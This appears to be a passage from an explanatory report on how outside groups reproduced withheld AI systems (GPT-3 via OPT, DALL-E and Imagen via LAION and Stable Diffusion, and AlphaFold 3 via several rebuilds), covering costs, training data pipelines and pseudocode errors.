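Training also became unstable. Sometimes the loss shot up, and the engineers restarted from an earlier snapshot with a smaller step size. They lowered the limit on the gradient's length from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they switched to a simpler optimiser, but learning stalled and they switched back. OPT's actual step-size schedule therefore reflects improvised fixes, and someone following only the planned schedule might have hit the same problems.

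*OPT-175B*, an online note on the logbook, estimates that, with these interruptions, the job was running only 52–59% of the time. Meta held the chips for at least 1.3 million chip-hours, nearly twice the figure in the cost table.

Failures increase with the number of chips. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) notes that one day on 4,096 A100s equals more than 11 years of use for a single chip. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, where one broken GPU stopped the whole job. Meta's later Llama 3 run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours. Per chip, that run was nearly four times as reliable as OPT's, and software handled almost all the restarts. Crashes are still a concern, and Foreman's *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026) devotes half of a lecture's roadmap to keeping them from wasting compute.

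BLOOM came from BigScience, an international collaboration that Hugging Face organised and the French state helped to fund. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 GPUs. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week.

### Which barriers mattered most

The most thorough study of this period is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched in 2022. Cottier examined nine models and consulted about 30 experts. He concluded that compute was the main barrier, followed by engineering expertise, and that data and ideas mattered much less.

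He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5–33 million, and that OPT's cost Meta $1.7 million. Most of the difference came from better chips. With failed runs and preliminary experiments included, the estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million. For a typical project, he estimates that total compute costs 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text.

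Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier thinks that with about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3, because they would have had to get nearly everything right the first time. With $10 million, a team of about four with two years' combined experience of large models would have been enough.

Cottier also estimated that the lack of suitable open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. Missing data, and missing code for preparing it, delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. These estimates are rough, with wide intervals, but the delays are small compared with the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT.

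Compute doesn't explain the whole two years, because some organisations could pay for it and chose not to share the result. OpenAI's best-equipped rival, DeepMind, had a better model called Gopher by December 2020, only seven months after OpenAI's paper, but didn't announce it for another year. Cottier found nine models broadly like GPT-3 that came before OPT, and their developers had not made any of the weights widely available. Most researchers had to wait until a company decided to give them a model.

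He thinks DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but didn't know that a language model this large would be so useful until OpenAI published its results. He guesses that without the papers, another organisation would have taken about six months longer to discover this, with an interval of one to 18 months.

Whether OPT was the first successful copy of GPT-3 is debatable. It roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of the 16 tests Meta used, and Cottier put its average score about 2% lower. But people who used both often found OPT much worse, and Cottier later wrote that he probably wouldn't have counted it as a successful replication. If OPT doesn't count, the delay was longer than 23 months.

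Using a finished model was far cheaper than making one. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM for a day, long enough to write 150 million words, cost about $240. He estimated that doing so required one strong computer science graduate with a few months to prepare, and thought hundreds or thousands of people could do it.

### How people turn the web into training data

Most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages full of advertising, menus and repetition. Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary pages from text they considered good, such as WebText, Wikipedia and books. It gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and they kept the page with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹. That probability was 42% for a page scoring 0.9, 2.6% for one scoring 0.5 and 0.2% for one scoring 0, so they kept a little unusual writing that scored low. Filtering reduced 45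 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

OpenAI described these steps but didn't release the text, so EleutherAI spent months assembling the Pile, which it published on 1 January 2021. The Pile holds 825 gibibytes from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code, chat logs and a filtered part of Common Crawl. EleutherAI extracted the Common Crawl text again from the original web pages, scored it with a classifier much as OpenAI had, and removed near-duplicates. In its tests of models with 1.3 billion weights, the one trained on unfiltered Common Crawl guessed the last word of a passage correctly about 44% of the time, against about 50% for the one trained on the Pile. A model trained on a simpler filtered web dataset did almost as well, so most of the gain on this test seems to come from removing junk rather than from adding variety.

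FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, applies the same approach to 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and contains about 15 trillion tokens. Its builders extracted the text, kept English, and discarded pages with signs of junk, such as too many very short or repeated lines. They removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that works as follows:

1. A program splits each page into overlapping five-word sequences, converts each sequence into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number.
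2. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share s of their distinct sequences that they have in common.
3. The program repeats this with 112 different functions and puts the results in 14 groups of eight.
4. If all eight numbers match in any group, the program treats the pages as duplicates. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The program matches 99% of pairs of pages that share 85% of their sequences, but only 5% of pairs that share half. It can find these matches without comparing every pair, which would be impossible for billions of pages.

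Removing more duplicates isn't always better. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all the snapshots, it lost most of the text in the older ones, and the remaining text was worse than the text it had removed. Deduplicating each snapshot separately produced better models. Black and colleagues saw no harm from training on the Pile's duplicates, although Zhang and colleagues found so many that they advised others to remove them.

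FineWeb-Edu provides the clearest evidence of the value of careful data selection. Hugging Face had a language model rate about 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings and used it to select the best 1.3 trillion tokens. In otherwise identical training runs, this filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed about a tenth as much text to reach the same MMLU score as models trained on some older open datasets, and therefore about a tenth of the compute, since C ≈ 6ND. The advantage is probably smaller for tasks that don't resemble exams.

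Finding such recipes takes compute too. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models to compare its choices and used about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour. Anyone who downloads the dataset avoids that expense.

Cottier's conclusion that data was a minor barrier applies best to English. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text by character count. Kim and colleagues collected 562 billion tokens for HyperCLOVA, nearly half of them from blogs, and drew heavily on Naver's own services. A competitor without a popular blogging site would have found it very hard to assemble the same dataset.

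Developers now guard their data more closely than their architectures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A typical technical report gives the number of tokens and a few broad categories, but not the exact sources, their proportions or the filtering rules. Companies also tend to withhold their post-training data, including expert-written answers and the practice tasks they use for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is an exception.

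Competition is one reason developers keep their training data secret, and copyright is another. Publishing the sources shows copyright holders what a developer used and could help them sue. The Pile included nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site, and a Danish rights group had that collection taken offline in 2023.

### Why GPT-3 gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Better chips are only part of the reason why a model like GPT-3 now costs less. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published a formula for a language model's loss:

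L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. It gives the same loss for 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens, which require only a third of the operations. OpenAI had made its model too large for the amount of text. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, later refitted the formula to data recovered from one of the paper's charts, and their version reduces the operations by a factor of only about 1.6.

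At the H100 prices above, a model with GPT-3's loss would cost between $150,000 and $280,000 today, compared with Cottier's figure of $12 million for the original. The smaller model is also cheaper to run. But it needs about four times as much text, and in 2022 the Pile held only about 300 billion tokens. FineWeb now provides enough text in English.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Mozilla reports that the lowest price for using a model of GPT-4's standard fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. However, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026.

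Leading developers get the same savings and use them to train larger models. In another Epoch study, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, each operation becomes 2.8 times as useful every year. A group with a fixed budget gains 2.8-fold a year, while a leader that also spends 2.4 times as much each year gains nearly sevenfold, not counting improvements in chips. The group with the fixed budget will eventually match any given model, but it will fall further behind the newest one.

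Training costs can differ widely between open-weight models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 120 times GPT-3's total, and used 31 million H100-hours, which would cost $62 million at $2 each. DeepSeek-V3, released later that year, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so the smaller number is N in the formula. It needed about ten times GPT-3's operations, and its final run cost $5.6 million, less than half of what Cottier thinks OpenAI paid in 2020. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Leading systems in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

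Money also doesn't guarantee access to chips. EleutherAI had a sponsor in 2021 and still waited months for hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, with exceptions that have changed several times. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply. Anyone with a credit card can rent eight H100s for an afternoon, but renting 16,000 in one building, with fast connections between them, means negotiating with one of a few companies, which can refuse.

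Some open developers have kept up because their budgets also grew and they can learn from the leaders' models by distillation. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation.

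## Open versions of DALL-E and Imagen

Groups trying to match GPT-3 mainly lacked chips, but those trying to reproduce DALL-E, OpenAI's first well-known image generator, also lacked data. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training DALL-E took about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of GPT-3's total. OpenAI trained it on 250 million captioned pictures, and nobody had published a collection nearly that large with reliable captions.

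Between January 2021 and May 2022, OpenAI and Google described DALL-E, DALL-E 2 and Imagen in detailed papers but did not release the models' weights. A volunteer began writing code for each one within days. Good public weights came months later, after other volunteers had assembled a dataset and a start-up had paid for the chips.

### DALL-E

OpenAI announced DALL-E on 5 January 2021. The model treats a picture as if it were more text. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, describe how it works:

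1. A tokenizer learns to compress each 256 × 256 picture into a 32 × 32 grid of image tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. This replaces 196,608 numbers with 1,024 tokens.
2. A transformer with 12 billion weights reads up to 256 tokens of caption and predicts the image tokens one at a time, much as GPT-3 predicts words.
3. The tokenizer turns the finished grid back into a picture.
4. The program makes 512 pictures this way, and a separate model called CLIP picks the ones that best match the caption.

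CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers u and one that turns a caption into a list v of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures so that the cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), is high for a matching picture and caption and low for a mismatched pair.

OpenAI published weights for CLIP, though not its training data. In February 2021 it also released DALL-E's tokenizer, and in the accompanying *Model Card* it invites others to train their own generators with it. OpenAI's *DALL-E* repository leaves out the transformer. VentureBeat reported at the time that the public got only a controlled demo.

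OpenAI never clearly explained why it withheld DALL-E's transformer. In its announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI acknowledged the potential for "significant, broad societal impacts" and promised to study bias and the effect on jobs, but didn't give these as reasons for withholding anything. DALL-E is therefore a weaker example of publication restraint than GPT-2.

The paper also includes a good deal of practical knowledge. The hardest part of the project was training in 16-bit numbers, which save memory. Some derivatives were so small that the 16-bit format rounded them to zero, so the team multiplied the derivatives in each block of layers by that block's own scaling factor. The appendix explains how to adjust these factors during training and lists the step sizes, the batch size and the rules for filtering captions.

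### DALL-E 2 and Imagen

The later models use diffusion, which makes a picture by removing noise. During training, the program takes a real picture x, mixes it with random noise ε and gives the network the result:

z = αx + σε

The network also receives the caption and predicts x, the real picture. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and x, and α and σ vary so that the training inputs range from slightly grainy pictures to almost pure noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time.

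Both models also rely on guidance, a way of making the picture follow the caption more closely. The training program hides the caption from the network some of the time, so the network learns to estimate the noise with a caption and without one. The program then combines the two estimates:

guided estimate = w × (estimate with caption) + (1 − w) × (estimate without caption)

If the estimates for one pixel are 0.6 with the caption and 0.5 without it, and w is 3, the guided estimate is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Guidance has increased the difference the caption makes from 0.1 to 0.3.

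DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A first network, the "prior", takes a caption and produces the list of numbers CLIP would give a matching picture. A diffusion network turns this list into a 64 × 64 picture, and two more enlarge it to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024.

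Google's Imagen followed in May. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) replaced CLIP and the prior with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. They left T5's weights unchanged and trained only the three diffusion networks, which have 2 billion, 600 million and 400 million weights. They trained the first on 256 of Google's TPU chips and the other two on 128.

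Outsiders already had many of these parts. CLIP and T5 were public. OpenAI had also released diffusion code and a reduced version of GLIDE, the earlier generator on which DALL-E 2's diffusion network is based. About 400 million of Imagen's 860 million training pairs came from the public dataset LAION-400M. The trained diffusion networks, their training code and the companies' own pictures remained private.

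OpenAI let people use DALL-E 2 but not download it. Access was first limited to a small number of trusted users. On 18 May, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 more people a week. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the service refused requests that its filters flagged, and a wider beta opened in July. Ramesh and colleagues worried about deceptive pictures that people would find harder to recognise as artificial. OpenAI also warned, as quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, that announcing the model might lead others to invest in the technology by showing what it could do.

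Google released neither code nor a demo for Imagen. Saharia and colleagues gave misuse, such as harassment and misinformation, as one reason. They were also worried about the training data, which included LAION-400M, because an audit of that dataset had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In their own tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. They said they would look for a way to allow outside auditing without unrestricted access.

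"Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding", the Imagen paper, includes short pieces of code for two techniques it describes as critical. One corrects for strong guidance, which pushes pixel values outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. At each step, the program finds a value s such that most pixel values lie between −s and s. If s is above 1, it limits every pixel to that range and divides by s. Someone working only from a general description of diffusion could easily have spent weeks looking for the cause of the oversaturated pictures.

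### Code first, weights later

| Date | Open version | Original | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Phil Wang's DALLE-pytorch (code) | DALL-E | Begun the same day |
| May 2021 | CogView | DALL-E | Under 5 months |
| July 2021 | DALL-E mini | DALL-E | 6 months |
| November 2021 | ruDALL-E | DALL-E | 10 months |
| April and May 2022 | Wang's versions of both (code) | DALL-E 2, Imagen | Begun within days |
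| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Different design | 4½ months after DALL-E 2, 3 after Imagen |
| April 2023 | DeepFloyd IF | Imagen | 11 months |

Phil Wang, an independent programmer, writes PyTorch versions of new methods and gives them away. RepositoryStats' *lucidrains / DALLE-pytorch* dates the start of his DALL-E project to 5 January 2021, the day OpenAI announced DALL-E and seven weeks before the paper appeared. He evidently thought the announcement was enough to begin with. Once OpenAI had released its tokenizer, his program could download it instead of training its own.

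The code alone couldn't generate much. A research engineer at Naver trained it on a small set of bird pictures, according to SourceForge's *DALL-E in Pytorch*. Training a model with DALL-E's range required a capable developer, and the first to publish the weights of such a model was in China.

CogView came from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) say in *CogView* that they had the idea independently, though OpenAI published first. They trained their 4-billion-weight model on 512 V100 chips, half as many as DALL-E used. By the usual formula, the training run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 57% of DALL-E's. The team had only 30 million captioned pictures, so the model trained on each one about 30 times, whereas DALL-E trained on each of its pictures fewer than two times.

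The CogView team also struggled with 16-bit training. An ordinary transformer of this size failed within 1,000 steps because some numbers became too large for the format. Ding and colleagues thought OpenAI's method was too complicated and poorly supported by existing frameworks, so they instead kept the numbers small by reordering some calculations and adding a rescaling step to each layer. They also disagreed with the decision by Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI to give the caption only an eighth of the weight in the loss. In CogView's small trials, predicting the caption was crucial, and with no weight on it the model produced pictures unrelated to the request.

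Ding and colleagues report a better FID than DALL-E's. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the overall statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. They compared the models on blurred pictures, which is reasonable because both tokenizers lose fine detail, but the result therefore doesn't measure sharpness. Reported FIDs also vary between papers. DALL-E's is 17.89 in Imagen's paper and about 28 in DALL-E 2's.

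DALL-E mini was a much smaller project. Boris Dayma, a machine learning consultant, started it with several others at a Hugging Face event in July 2021. They saved effort by using a tokenizer that other researchers had trained. *DALL·E mini* reports that they used 15 million captioned pictures and trained for three days on a single eight-core TPU. At $2.40 an hour, that comes to about $173. Dayma, Patil and Cuenca say the model is 27 times smaller than DALL-E and produces worse pictures.

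Dayma kept improving the model. According to Ecosyste.ms, the computing came from the same Google programme that had lent TPUs to the students who copied GPT-2. In June 2022 the model suddenly became popular. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* reports that it was making about 50,000 pictures a day and had been trained on 30 million pictures that Dayma had filtered to remove sexual and violent ones. OpenAI was still letting people into DALL-E 2 a thousand at a time, so the first image generator many people used was a rather poor imitation of a model OpenAI had announced 17 months earlier.

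The Russian bank Sber released ruDALL-E in November 2021. The public version had 1.3 billion weights and took captions in Russian. Sber had also trained a version with 12 billion weights, the same size as DALL-E, but at first offered it only through its cloud service.

None of these projects made DALL-E itself available. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a test that uses pictures of food, evaluated two small public imitations because DALL-E's weights were still unavailable. The results apply to those imitations and may be weak evidence about the original.

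### How volunteers built LAION

In 2021, volunteers who had met through Wang's DALL-E project formed LAION to build a public dataset of captioned pictures. They thank Wang for inspiring their community. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) released 400 million image-caption pairs because no public dataset was big enough to train a model like CLIP or DALL-E from scratch. The much larger LAION-5B followed at the end of March 2022, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

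Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, explain how they made the larger one:

1. They searched Common Crawl, the source of most of GPT-3's text, for images with "alt-text". This is the description that a web page provides for people who can't see the image.
2. A program identified the language of each description.
3. About 300 cheap cloud machines downloaded the images. Each could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.
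4. The team discarded descriptions shorter than five characters, images smaller than 5 kilobytes, and files that looked malicious or redundant.
5. CLIP compared each image with its description. The team removed English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26.

The CLIP filter removed about 90% of 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. At the speed given, 300 machines would need four to six months to download 50 billion images, which is slow but affordable. LAION publishes only the links and descriptions, so users have to download the images themselves.

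LAION was able to build its dataset because OpenAI had published CLIP, a model that had learned which captions fit which images. OpenAI withheld the images it had trained CLIP on, but LAION used the model to choose replacements from the web. Web descriptions are often spam or lists of keywords, and 50 billion of them were too many to check by hand. Schuhmann and colleagues thank OpenAI for releasing the model.

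They also tested how good a substitute the dataset was by training new versions of CLIP on it, using between 128 and 400 A100 chips. They scored the models on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles:

| Large CLIP model trained on | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.6% | 69.0% |
| LAION-400M | 72.8% | 59.9% |
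| LAION's 2.32 billion English pairs | 75.2% | 65.5% |

With the same number of pairs, LAION's data gave somewhat worse results than OpenAI's, especially on ObjectNet. With nearly six times as many, it almost matched OpenAI's on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet. OpenAI seems to have chosen its pictures more carefully. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for about 500,000 terms and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones. LAION's filter also passes on CLIP's mistakes, because it keeps the pairs that CLIP scores as good matches.

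### Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF

Stable Diffusion, released on 22 August 2022, was the first public model that ordinary users widely treated as an alternative to DALL-E 2. It uses the method from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* rather than reimplementing DALL-E 2 or Imagen. German university researchers and colleagues had published that paper with code in December 2021, before either of the withheld models appeared.

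The main idea behind Stable Diffusion was to run diffusion on a compressed version of the picture. One network shrinks a 512 × 512 picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, the diffusion network removes noise from the smaller version, and the first network then expands the result. This greatly reduces the computation needed for training and use, so the finished model could run on a good gaming graphics card. Stable Diffusion reads captions with OpenAI's public CLIP and was trained on parts of LAION-5B, including 120 million pictures that a simple program had selected as attractive using the numbers CLIP produced for them.

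Stability AI, a London start-up, paid to train Stable Diffusion. The run used 256 A100 chips for a total of about 150,000 chip-hours, which the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, valued at $600,000. That was far too much for most hobbyists but little for a company, and much less than Meta had spent on OPT. Stability AI also helped to fund LAION.

It is hard to say how close Stable Diffusion came to the withheld models. On Imagen's own set of difficult prompts, people strongly preferred Imagen's pictures to those of an earlier public latent diffusion model, but that test predates Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more data. If Stable Diffusion is comparable to the withheld models, OpenAI led by about four and a half months and Google by three. OpenAI couldn't have lengthened its lead by leaving more out of its paper, because Stable Diffusion's developers didn't need the paper. The publicity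 around DALL-E 2 may have made it easier to raise money for an open alternative, as OpenAI had feared, but this is difficult to prove.

Direct copies took longer. The Korean company Kakao Brain released Karlo, a model with DALL-E 2's design, in December 2022, and DeepFloyd, a laboratory within Stability AI, released DeepFloyd IF in April 2023. IF follows Imagen closely, with the same T5 model to encode captions and the same sequence of three picture sizes, but its first diffusion network has 4.3 billion weights, about twice as many as Imagen's. DeepFloyd reported an FID of 6.66, slightly better than Imagen's 7.27. IF's licence initially allowed only research use.

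IF came out 11 months after Imagen partly because Stable Diffusion was already available and cheaper to run, so there was less reason to hurry. The difficulty of the job explains at most part of the delay, and missing code doesn't explain it, since Wang's version was public for almost all of that time.

### Harms after release

OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own servers, so it could refuse requests or ban users. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that hid sexual images, but anyone running the model on their own computer could turn the filter off with a small change to the code. People could also train the model further on photographs of a particular person. Some people used open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and offenders used them to make images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding thousands of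 such images on a single forum.

Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter illegal images out of the training data, but they labeled most other offensive material instead of deleting it so that researchers could study it. They warned that their filters were imperfect and recommended the dataset for academic research only. Stable Diffusion was already public when their paper appeared in October 2022.

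In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Child protection organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION took its datasets offline, checked the links against lists from those organisations, and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, a version with more than 2,000 links to suspected material removed. It could not repair copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on them. Outsiders could find these links because the dataset was public, but they cannot run the same check on the pictures that OpenAI and Google collected privately.

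### Open image models in 2026

Few people now need to rebuild an image generator from a paper, because several companies release the weights of capable ones. Black Forest Labs, founded in 2024 by some of the researchers behind latent diffusion, publishes several of its FLUX models, and Alibaba publishes Qwen-Image. These companies keep their training images private, as most developers of open language models do with their text. Researchers who want to train their own version of CLIP still most often use LAION, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*.

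## AlphaFold 3, published without its code

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, was trained on data that anyone can download, whereas OpenAI and Google trained their image generators partly on private pictures. Google DeepMind and its drug discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, described the model in Nature on 8 May 2024. They set out the method in 31 blocks of pseudocode, which lists a program's steps for a human reader. Instead of releasing the code or weights, they offered a free website that ran the model. Four months later, outsiders could download a rebuilt model that matched AlphaFold 3 on one of the main tests.

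### From AlphaFold 2 to a cloud of atoms

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published with its code in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended this to predicting how proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs fit together.

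Both models first estimate which parts of the molecules lie close together. One source of evidence is a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), which lines up the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch.

The models differ most in how they turn this information into a structure. AlphaFold 2 treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, then rotates its side chain by a few angles. That suits the standard amino acids, but a new drug isn't built from standard pieces. AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion, like the image generators DALL-E 2 and Imagen. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes noise from their coordinates rather than from pixels. The network has to get the bonds right when there is little noise and the overall shape right when there is a lot, so DeepMind could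 drop most of AlphaFold 2's special rules for chemistry.

Diffusion also made the model generate ordered structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues reduced the problem through distillation, adding to the training data structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 that predicts such parts as long, loose loops. AlphaFold-Multimer was already public, so outsiders could do the same.

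### The protest and the release

The website allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only certain small molecules, so a chemist couldn't use it to test a new drug candidate. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to Nature's editors, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that nobody could properly check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. They pointed out that Nature's policies call for authors to share code with reviewers and readers, and predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort". Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

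After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model within six months, with weights for academic use. The letter eventually gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

Nature defended itself in an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024), which argued that companies do much of the world's research and often don't publish it, so journals should work with them to get it published and peer reviewed. The journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, also appeared to suggest to reporters that biosecurity was a reason for making an exception. An essay from the biochemists' society ASBMB, *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, objects that DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason.

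DeepMind's stated reason for withholding the code was largely commercial. Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, and DeepMind said that offering the model through a website struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting that business, according to a Nature news story excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. AlphaFold 3 is therefore at best a mixed example of publication restraint, but whatever the motive, withholding the code still tested whether outsiders could reimplement the model without it.

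DeepMind released the code for running the model on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper, and Nature recorded the change in an *Addendum*. Anyone may use the code non-commercially. Academics have to fill in a form to get the weights, and Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users to expect approval in two or three days. DeepMind kept the training code private, and it was still unavailable a year later, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025).

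### Five rebuilds

| Model | Developer | Release | Licence | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial | Comparable to AlphaFold 3 for proteins, nucleic acids and ordinary small molecules |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 9 September 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 | 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | MIT | About equal to Chai-1 |
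| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (report) | Apache 2.0 for version 1 | State of the art on several tests |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | Columbia University and partners | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Equal to AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, not yet on everything |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both allow commercial use, which DeepMind's terms forbid.

PoseBusters is a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached. A prediction succeeds if the small molecule's atoms are within 2 ångströms of their true positions, as a root-mean-square average. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. The one-point difference that *Chai-1* reports between Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 is about four molecules, so the two models are effectively tied on this test.

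The start-up Chai Discovery released the weights for Chai-1 and the code for running them. It also offered a free website that companies could use for drug discovery (*Introducing Chai-1*, 2024). The company didn't release its training code, so other groups could run the model but couldn't easily retrain it.

The Boltz-1 team published everything, including the training code and data. Ouyang reports in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that a small team, mostly PhD students, built the model in four months. They had never trained anything nearly as large, and they got chips from the US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics.

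In *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues compared their model only with Chai-1, because they had asked DeepMind for AlphaFold 3's weights and hadn't yet received them. The two models performed about equally on 520 recent structures. Boltz-1 did better with small molecules on a second test, but that test had only 15 relevant targets. The claim that Boltz-1 reached AlphaFold 3's level therefore rested on an indirect comparison through Chai-1. Boltz-1 also sometimes placed two whole protein chains on top of each other, a physically impossible arrangement that AlphaFold 3 occasionally produces too.

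OpenFold3 took much longer, even though Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and started on AlphaFold 3 soon after the paper appeared. In November 2024, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* reported that it was expected by the end of the year. The preview came out on 28 October 2025, nearly 18 months after the paper, and its developers still listed matching AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule as future work. The group had set itself a harder task than its rivals. OpenFold describes its aim as a "bitwise reproduction" of AlphaFold 3, whereas Chai Discovery and the MIT team could change anything as long as their models still scored well.

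### Mistakes in the pseudocode

The first people to implement the pseudocode found places where it was probably wrong. The biotech start-up Ligo lists three in *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation*, its early rebuild, which at first handled only single proteins. Wohlwend and colleagues made the same three changes and suspected that some of the differences were reporting mistakes in the paper.

One problem was the order of operations. Four blocks near the start of the network update the MSA information and copy it into a table of pairs, and only the table goes on to the rest of the network. In the pseudocode, each block copies before it updates, so the last block's update never reaches the table and is wasted. Both teams moved the copying after the update. Ligo could point to AlphaFold 2, where the equivalent steps come in the corrected order.

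A second mistake seems to be a plus sign that should have been a multiplication sign. The loss for each training example has a weight that depends on the amount of noise t:

published: (t² + σ²) / (t + σ)²

corrected: (t² + σ²) / (t × σ)²

Here σ is a constant, equal to 16. The formulas behave very differently:

| Noise t | Published weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.98 | 39 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
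| 160 | 0.83 | 0.004 |

The corrected formula gives slightly noisy examples far more weight than very noisy ones, where large errors are unavoidable. With the published formula, the program would still run, but a very noisy example would count about 200 times as much as it should, and the network would learn mostly from nearly hopeless guesses. However, DeepMind had cited the public paper its diffusion method came from, and that paper has the multiplication sign.

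The third problem concerned residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information and gradients can pass through a deep network easily. The pseudocode left them out of the diffusion network:

published: a ← attention(a) + transition(a)

changed: a ← a + attention(a), then a ← a + transition(a)

Ligo was least sure about this one, since DeepMind might have omitted the connections on purpose. Ligo tried both versions, and the network learned much faster with the connections.

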